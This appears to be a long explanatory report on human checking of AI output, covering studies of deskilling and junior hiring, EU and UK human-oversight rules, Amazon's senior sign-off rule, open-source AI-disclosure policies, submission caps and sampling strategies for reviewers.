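In a randomised experiment by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code, which is the skill a checker needs.

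That was one short task with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much people learn over years at work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a similar result from an experiment in which students who had solved maths problems with a standard GPT-4 interface did worse on later exams without AI than students who had never had it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors didn't get worse, but they didn't learn to find more polyps on their own either.

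How people use AI probably affects how much they learn. Shumsky says that software engineers who ask an AI to explain its reasoning, and go back and forth with it, tend to learn more than those who copy its output. Engineers are more likely to copy when they have a deadline.

Beginners also learn from colleagues, and AI may change that too. In a study published in December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many questions that staff used to take to a colleague now went to Anthropic's model, Claude, first. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

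Both parts of that remark are plausible. An AI model is always available, and nobody feels embarrassed to ask it something basic. But people can't learn from it that one warehouse always reports a month late if nobody has written that down. The study relied largely on self-reports at a company that makes the model and employs unusually skilled engineers. It can't show whether the company's junior staff will become good checkers.

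### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed figures come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022 there were therefore 89 in 2026, when there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace. The shortfall is

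1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%.

In data to July 2025, the employment gap for young workers was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employers were hiring fewer young people, mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but weren't dismissing more of them.

Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Interest rates rose in 2022, remote work may have made beginners harder to train, and the pandemic disrupted education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how much further employment of 22–25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth.

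| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work only a little, although another team using online profiles and job advertisements found that remote work explained more. Allowing for education halves the gap, and the last two figures aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect of education is hard to interpret, because graduates may have had a bad few years for unrelated reasons, or AI may affect them most because it is good at what universities teach.

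The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they were roughly where they had been in 2018–2019, so the end of the boom doesn't fully explain the later decline.

The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large census survey, and the survey gap could have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, where people often work in the sort of offices that pass around AI drafts, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

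Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, using US résumés and job advertisements from 2015 to 2025. Firms that adopted generative AI hired significantly fewer juniors after 2023, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The drop was largest for graduates of middle-ranking universities, and there was none for those from the top or bottom. However, firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and some might have cut junior hiring anyway.

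In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing their jobs. The report also names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes.

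The 1.5 million covers white-collar workers of all ages. The report's figure for beginners is more modest. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed.

The argument continued through the autumn. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, judged that new research had strengthened the evidence of AI's role but hadn't ruled out the slump in technology hiring as an explanation. Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, covered a report concluding that AI was neither the main nor the only cause of graduate unemployment.

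The reason graduates aren't being hired matters less for predicting the supply of checkers than it does in economics. A graduate who couldn't get an analyst's job because of high interest rates misses the same experience as one who lost out to AI. The cause mainly affects how long the problem will last, since hiring would recover when interest rates fell but might not if AI were the cause.

It also matters where the graduates go instead. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) reports that many end up in retail and food service, where they won't learn to check a budget. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) notes anecdotal reports that others may be joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. This second group would still become experts, though perhaps with less accomplished mentors.

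Junior jobs are changing in content as well as number. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds from job advertisements that employers are moving junior hiring between kinds of work and redesigning the jobs themselves. Counting junior jobs can't show how much practice beginners get. A company could hire as many junior analysts as before and still train fewer experts if a model does all the analysis.

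### How a shortage would develop

Suppose a profession has 100 experts and training takes six years. Each year 8% of the experts leave and 8 newly trained juniors replace them, so the number stays at 100. Then employers halve their intake of juniors.

For six years nothing changes, because the juniors who finish were hired before the cut. After that, only 4 finish each year, and the number of experts after *n* more years is

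50 + 50 × 0.92ⁿ.

| Years since the cut | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 100 |
| 11 | 83 |
| 16 | 72 |
| 26 | 59 |
| Eventually | 50 |

The number settles at 50 because 8% of 50 is 4, the number who finish training each year.

The delay makes the problem easy to miss and slow to fix. If employers notice in year 11, when 83 experts are left, and immediately return to the old intake, the number of experts still falls for another six years, to 70, because the first extra recruits don't finish training until then.

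Halving the intake is a much larger drop than any in the hiring data. If intake fell by a fifth, there would still be 93 experts in year 11 and 80 in the long run. The example also assumes that experts don't delay retirement when they become scarce and that every junior completes the training. But it treats all experts as equally good, when some may be losing skills and future ones may have had less practice.

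A single employer has little reason to prevent a shortage. If it pays to train a junior, that person may leave for a competitor. Hiring an expert trained elsewhere can be cheaper, but this works only while enough other employers keep training people. The payroll data fit the early years of the example, when there are fewer beginners but still enough experienced staff. The data would look the same if employers needed fewer beginners and no shortage was coming.

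### Why there may be no shortage

AI might help people become experts sooner. The World Economic Forum (2026) suggests that newcomers could use it to test ideas quickly, and could learn about the business by monitoring AI output and keeping its quality high. But beginners are the least able to tell when the output is wrong. Checking could teach them if an expert showed them what they had missed, as the editor did for the student journalists, but that takes the expert's time.

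Faster training also wouldn't prevent the decline in the example. If AI cut training from six years to three, the juniors already in training would finish early, creating a temporary surplus of experts. After that, still only 4 would finish each year, and the number of experts would fall towards 50 as before. But employers who noticed a shortage could reverse it in half the time.

A profession may also need fewer experts. Ide's model implies that a technology that does beginners' work and makes experts more productive is purely beneficial if the supply of expertise stays the same, and harmful only if that supply then falls too far. With 83 experts instead of 100, each would have no more to check than before if the work needing an expert also fell by 17%.

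That may be easy in some fields, since many drafts matter too little for an expert to read. But AI also increases the number of drafts. If that number grew by 10% a year, it would nearly triple in 11 years. The share of drafts that needed an expert would then have to fall by about 70% to keep the load on each of the 83 the same.

The strongest reason for optimism is how fast AI is improving. In the example, the first small class of juniors finishes in year seven, and AI will have changed a great deal by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering tests rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. If models become reliable enough to need no expert check, or can do the checking themselves, a shortage of human checkers may never matter.

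Taylor argues that better AI won't make the problem go away, because people give it harder tasks as it improves, so there will always be some that it does badly. That has been true so far, but human experts may not always be the ones who can spot the mistakes. On the hardest tasks, a model may eventually be a better judge than any of them.

Employers have to decide how many juniors to hire before they know which of these is right. To tell whether its AI has become good enough to go unchecked, a company needs someone who knows the work to examine a sample of the AI's output. The accountants' employer no longer had such a person when its client found the errors.

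## What do oversight rules assume about the human checker?

Laws can require an employer to put a person in charge of an AI system, but they can't ensure that this person can do the job. The EU's AI Act and Britain's data protection law both rely on human oversight, in which an organisation expects a person to monitor an AI system and correct or stop it. The EU law requires oversight of certain systems. The British law lets organisations make decisions without human involvement, but gives the people affected extra rights when they do.

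### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The returns report in the invented case belongs to neither group, so these rules don't require the company to have anyone check it.

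Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
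- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define "necessary", and it lets deployers organise their own resources. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs needn't show whether anyone read the output.

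These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay was partly because many of the technical standards weren't ready, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

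The amendments left the wording on competence, training, authority and support unchanged, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. But they softened a broader duty that covers staff who use any AI system, high-risk or not. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that these staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they only have to support its development and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

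### The British test

Britain's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they permit such decisions subject to safeguards, whereas the old rules generally banned them, with narrow exceptions. The new rules cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit or rejecting a job applicant.

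*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended for the UK, treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to automating decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

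The law doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about what counts. For now, the most detailed account is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists five things the person involved should do or have:

1. Review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome.
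2. Be able to influence the outcome.
3. Have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
4. Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
5. Take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what they did. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions would have had no human involvement. The guidance may still change, since it was a draft for a consultation that ran until 29 May (ICO, 2026).

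An automated decision is still automated if someone reviews it after a complaint. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls such a review "human intervention" and distinguishes it from "human involvement", which has to come earlier.

### What the rules presume

Both sets of rules depend on there being a checker who knows the subject, has time, sees the evidence and is allowed to say no. The table shows how far each set provides for these conditions.

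| The checker | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | UK law and draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | The deployer must assign someone | Optional, but without one the safeguards apply |
| Knows the subject | "Necessary competence", undefined | Must understand the system |
| Has time | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it | Not mentioned, though every decision needs a review |
| Sees the evidence | Must be able to interpret the output | Must consider the relevant data and factors |
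| May say no | Can override or stop the system | Can change the decision |

The rules are best at giving the checker the power to say no. Many informal checkers lack that power. They can correct a draft but can't stop a colleague from sending the next one. But the power helps less if the checker can't tell when to use it, as Woods observed about expert systems in 1985.

The rules are vaguer about what the checker must know, and most of the knowledge they do specify is about the AI system. The senior colleague in the invented case didn't need to know anything about language models, only what returns usually cost. "Necessary competence" could include that kind of knowledge, but the deployer has to decide whether it does.

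Article 14 also seems to rely a good deal on awareness of automation bias. But a warning helps less than knowing where to look, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment missed most silent defects even though they had been warned.

Neither text specifies how long a check should take. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions in the UK, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent", a standard that also sets no length of time.

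### How many people a rule implies

Suppose an organisation's AI system produces 2,000 outputs a day and a proper check takes five minutes:

2,000 × 5 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours.

That is 24 people working seven-hour days. They would be busy 99% of the time, with almost no time to spare for a difficult case or to cover a colleague's holiday, so a backlog would soon form. Keeping them busy about 80% of the time would take 30 people. One person working alone would have less than 13 seconds for each output.

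The AI Act doesn't generally require this much checking. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a deployer might reasonably monitor the system as a whole and look closely at only some outputs. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If all 2,000 outputs were matches of this kind, the organisation would need 48 people instead of 24. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate.

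In Britain, the full sum applies to an organisation that relies on human involvement to keep its decisions outside the rules on automation. It could instead automate the decisions openly and review them on request. If 2% of the people affected asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 20 hours a day, which is work for about three people. The cheapest option is to claim that a person is involved in every decision while employing too few people for that to be true.

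The ICO has estimated what its guidance will cost organisations, but not what checking decisions will cost them. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) assumes that a manager costing £35 an hour takes 3 hours and 10 minutes to read the guidance, which comes to £111. At the same hourly cost, checking 2,000 decisions a day would cost about £5,800 a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ICO was assessing only its guidance and attributes most compliance costs to the law itself. Reviewers may also earn less than managers. Even so, an employer who budgeted only £111 would have far too little to pay for the checking.

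### Checks that exist only on paper

The ICO looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools, which typically score each applicant on how well they fit the job. Most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to look properly at applicants with low scores.

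In the ICO's case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can read all their answers. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them, so the applicants who most need someone to question their score are the least likely to get that review. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

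Employers themselves report much better oversight. The ICO's impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its output, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covered AI in general, so it doesn't directly contradict the recruitment findings. The employer in the case study could truthfully have counted itself among the 84%.

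Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person supposedly supervises the AI but cannot in practice judge its output independently. The person may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. They then end up just confirming the output, and a record of their review is little evidence that anyone could have stopped a mistake.

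Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test how much power reviewers actually have, instead of just stating that a human is in the loop. For example, an organisation could set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and check afterwards whether reviewers had been able to change outcomes. The article is a perspective piece without new data, so it can't show how often oversight exists only on paper.

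Regulators will have to decide how thoroughly to test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The manager in the ICO's case study might well have passed a checklist, having had the training, the evidence and the power to choose. An experiment could have added some good applicants with red scores, without the manager knowing, and counted how many the manager selected anyway.

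### Can a weak check be worse than none?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so adopt it without dealing with its faults.

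Suppose caseworkers get 70 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and an algorithm would get 100 wrong. The agency approves the algorithm because a person will review each decision. If the reviewers correct 20 of the 100 errors and never overturn a correct decision, 80 errors remain, and the public is worse off. The reviewers would have to correct 30 to match the old system.

The argument is strongest when the promise of oversight persuades the agency to buy an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. If the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, even a check that catches 20 errors is an improvement. A weak check is also no reason to reject an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell which of these applies, so Green's second claim is harder to test than his first.

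Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes a similar complaint about Article 14, saying that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. That is too strong as a general claim, because human checkers do catch some errors, but the Act doesn't set a minimum for how many they must catch.

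### Who takes the blame

A named checker also gives an organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the control-room operators, who had misunderstood what was happening partly because a panel light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions when the autopilot disconnected.

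The person who signs off 2,000 outputs a day is in a similar position. After a serious error, an investigator will find that person's name next to the approval, but may find no record that they had only 13 seconds to check the output. An informal checker is less likely to be blamed, because there is usually no sign that she saw the error. If her employer makes her the official reviewer, she gains authority and perhaps a claim to working time for checking, but she also becomes easier to blame.

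Blaming the person is sometimes fair. A lawyer who files an invented citation could have looked it up. Elish's point applies when people had responsibility without enough control, so time and evidence matter as much as the formal power to say no. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer, but they don't stop an employer from disciplining the overseer.

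### The case for the rules

Much of this criticism is about employers who don't follow the rules. An organisation that assigns an overseer who lacks competence or support will be breaching Article 26 once the article applies. An overseer with too little time could then cite the article to ask for more, but a senior colleague who fixes drafts between her own tasks has no such rule to cite.

The rules also don't assume people will catch everything. Article 14 says oversight should "prevent or minimise" risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems are applied. A moderately good check can be useful as one safeguard among several. The ICO likewise says that meaningful human involvement can be a safeguard in its own right, as long as every applicant gets it, not just the high scorers.

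Vague wording also has some advantages. Five minutes of checking might be far too long for one kind of output and far too short for another, so a fixed minimum in the law would often be wrong. The drawback is that organisations learn what "necessary support" means only when a regulator or court tells them.

Regulators have started to check whether human oversight happens in practice. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. If the authorities look at what happened to rejected applicants, as the ICO did, employers will find it harder to rely on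 a nominal human check.

### Amazon's senior engineers

Amazon created a similar duty for itself without a law requiring it. In March 2026, its shopping website had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

Amazon called a large group of engineers to a meeting about the outages. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards.

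Junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon had always had code reviews, but the senior help that a junior might once have asked for when something looked risky was now required for every one of these changes.

Amazon disputed part of this story. According to Wharton, the company said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code hadn't caused it. An engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The briefing note listed AI as one factor among others, so the two accounts may be closer than the headlines suggest. Outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to the other outages.

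If Amazon's explanation is right, requiring a senior engineer to sign off on code only partly solves the problem. The code could look sound to a reviewer who didn't know it was based on outdated advice. A senior engineer who happened to know that the wiki page was out of date might catch the error, but being senior doesn't guarantee that knowledge. The rule also works only if juniors say when they have used AI, and it gives them a reason not to, because they can avoid waiting for a senior by not declaring it.

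The new duty came after Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate redundancies in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. Those totals cover many kinds of staff, so they don't show how many experienced engineers left. Nor do they show that the cuts caused the outages. But the cuts make it less safe to assume that the remaining senior engineers had time to spare.

Suppose such a rule covers a team of 12 junior and mid-level engineers and three seniors. If each of the 12 submits two AI-assisted changes a day and each change takes half an hour to review, the seniors have 12 hours of reviewing a day, or four hours each. If one senior leaves, the other two have six hours each and almost no time for their own work. Neither The Decoder nor Wharton mentions extra staff or a lighter workload for Amazon's seniors, though the company may have provided them without publicising it. Otherwise,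 the seniors would have to delay changes, read faster or drop other work.

Three months later, Eric Brandwine, a security engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, criticised this general approach. He told the technology news site The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He said that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compared them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

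Brandwine was talking about approving agents' actions, not about the March rule, and he was drawing on experience rather than measurements. But a senior who signs off a long series of mostly correct changes faces much the same problem. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells AI services and stands to gain if customers let agents run without waiting for a person.

Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, tight limits on what it may do and a log showing whom it acted for, and that person remains responsible for any damage. This takes the blame off the final reviewer but could shift it to the engineer who started the agent. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the engineer had over the agent's limits and whether the company allowed enough time to set them properly.

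## What can be done when expert time is scarce?

Amazon's rule gave senior engineers more to review but, as far as outsiders can tell, no extra time to do it. An employer in that position can try to save expert time by having the people who submit work do more, accepting less work for review, pointing experts to the most likely errors, checking only a sample, watching for trends, or automating some of the checking.

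### Rules for people who send AI work

Open-source projects have some of the most explicit rules for senders. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked at 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found that 118 had a policy on contributors' use of AI. Of these policies, 60 (51%) required contributors to disclose it, and 74% required a person to oversee the work. Only 6% of all the projects studied therefore had a disclosure rule.

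A few months later, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified a larger set of 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects.

| What the policy does | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
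| Makes the contributor accountable for the work | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |

Disclosure helps reviewers because it warns them not to take a fluent description as a sign of care. But when Hora and colleagues sorted what projects required contributors to disclose, the main categories were how they had used AI, which tool they had used and how much of the work it had done. There was no category for what the contributor had checked, though knowing that would probably save a reviewer more time.

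Some of the rules are also vague. Hora and Robbes quote one project that wants disclosure when AI wrote "a significant portion" of the code and another that wants it when contributors used AI "meaningfully". ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require disclosure, because it regards AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any tags naming an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of every line.

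Many people who send bad AI code don't disclose that they used AI. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or labels. They found 1,786, in 76 of the projects. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of these pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

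The 13.9% is not a reliable estimate of the disclosure rate for AI code in general, because the sample leaves out everyone who disclosed their AI use and sent good work, and some of the projects may not have required disclosure. Maintainers can also be wrong about who used AI. In 117 cases, the only reason they gave was that the code looked AI-generated. There is some evidence that policies help. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, found more disclosure in projects that had adopted one, though those projects may have differed in other ways too.

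Maintainers still have to enforce the rules. They flagged 97.5% of the slop pull requests. Of those that were closed, maintainers closed 90.0% and bots only 5.9%. This needn't take long, as half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours and the typical one had a single comment. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, mostly in two projects that together supplied 42% of the sample. Closing a pull request without comment saves an expert's time, but a well-meaning newcomer learns nothing from it.

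Rules on ownership can go beyond disclosure, for example by requiring contributors to explain their changes. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies their projects were likely to adopt, 67% chose requiring contributors to show that they understood their work, and 63% chose disclosure. The researchers rated disclosure as low effort for a project and proof of understanding as medium effort, since someone has to judge the explanation. The survey did not test whether these remedies work.

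### Making authors explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a stricter version of the same idea. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why it matters. The organisers worry about talks where the speaker can't answer basic questions.

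For the 2027 conference, every paper therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but the presenter must be a listed author, visible on screen. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

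Optional viewing matters because of the numbers. The public list from STOC showed 1,665 submissions. At 25 minutes each, their videos would last

1,665 × 25 minutes ≈ 694 hours.

If three of the programme committee's 99 members watched each recorded talk, each member would spend about 21 hours watching. As it is, authors do most of the work. An author who understands the paper may need an afternoon to record a talk, but one who doesn't has to learn the material first.

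The video could still fail as a test. An author can read a script written by a model, and a nervous speaker may do worse than a confident one who understands less. A good talk also doesn't show that the proof is right. STOC describes all its new rules as experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027.

An office could do something similar with a five-minute conversation. If the analyst in the invented case had to explain the returns report to the senior colleague, she would ask why returns had tripled, and the analyst would have to go back to the sales tables. But the conversation takes five minutes of her time, and she would have spotted that error in seconds anyway. The conversation would be more useful for errors she can't see at a glance.

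### Limiting how much comes in

A cap on submissions protects checkers whether or not the work is good. In the earlier queue example, cutting arrivals from nine items a day to eight halved the average turnaround.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without peer review, began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. In September, the server received 40,363 papers, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

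Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, whereas submissions grew by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. We can't tell from a single month how many papers would have arrived without the cap. October may also have been unusual, because STOC required authors to submit their papers to arXiv before its own 2 November deadline.

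The cap is easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. A cap also won't reduce volume much unless a few people send a large share of the work, but the slop pull requests came from 1,074 contributors, most of whom had sent just one. Hora and colleagues found a project that advises contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time, but such a limit would have stopped only a minority of the slop pull requests.

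Conferences have had similar trouble. STOC limits each author to five papers but still received about twice its usual 800 submissions, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 its organisers had expected. The AI conference ICLR allows 20 papers per author for 2027, but only one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. By STOC's figures, ICLR's submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000. Both conferences might have received even more without a limit.

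Caps also hold up good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that even papers arXiv rejects count towards the limit, and that volunteer moderators' hours now determine how much science enters the record each month. That overstates the effect, since the total went up, but a researcher with three sound papers does have to wait or find a co-author to submit one.

Rules that single out newcomers can also make it harder to train future checkers, because newcomers learn partly by submitting work and getting a response. ICLR's one-paper limit is an example, and Raskin and colleagues describe a project that doesn't allow generative AI in a first contribution. Such rules make sense for reviewers, who know least about newcomers' work.

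### Pointing to likely errors

Experts can also check faster if something directs them to the parts most likely to be wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment in which business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. The highlights were meant to add "friction", a small obstacle that stops people from accepting the text without thinking. Accuracy went up, and the task didn't take significantly longer.

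This result is promising because most ways of improving a check take more time. But Accenture developed the tool itself, and the participants worked directly with AI output rather than a colleague's report. Highlights would help the recipient of a report only if the sender left them in or the recipient ran the tool again.

Highlighting can also draw attention away from everything else. In the British mammography study, readers seemed to take the absence of an AI mark as reassurance. Suppose a colleague normally finds 50% of errors. With highlighting, she finds 90% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones. If the tool marks 80% of all errors, she finds

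0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

If the tool marks only 40% of the errors, she finds 48%, slightly fewer than without it. In this example, the tool has to mark at least 43% of the errors to be worth using. An employer therefore needs to know what share of errors a highlighter marks in the company's own documents, which requires someone to check some of them without it.

### Checking a random sample

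Experts could instead check a few drafts thoroughly and let the rest through. If 1% of drafts contain an error, the chance that 300 random checks will include at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Checking a random sample of a model's work is a good way to learn about the model, but it removes few errors. Suppose a company produces 10,000 drafts, 100 of them with an error. A sample of 300 will contain about 3 of those errors, leaving about 97 uncorrected. At 25 minutes a check, the sample takes 125 hours, while checking everything would take nearly 4,200.

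The 95% figure holds only if the checker finds every error in the sample. If she finds only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78%, and she needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. She may well miss some, since people tend to overlook errors as rare as 3 in 300.

The company can measure what share of errors a checker catches by planting some, as the researchers in the breast-screening service did when they inserted known cancers. Suppose the checker finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and 3 real ones in a sample of 300. The sample then probably contained about 5 real errors (3 ÷ 0.6), so the error rate is nearer 1.7% than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the numbers are so small. Someone also has to remove the planted errors afterwards.

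A senior colleague who checks only the drafts that look odd to her will find more errors per hour, but the company needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. It may be best for her to spend most of her time on drafts where a mistake would be expensive and the rest on a random selection.

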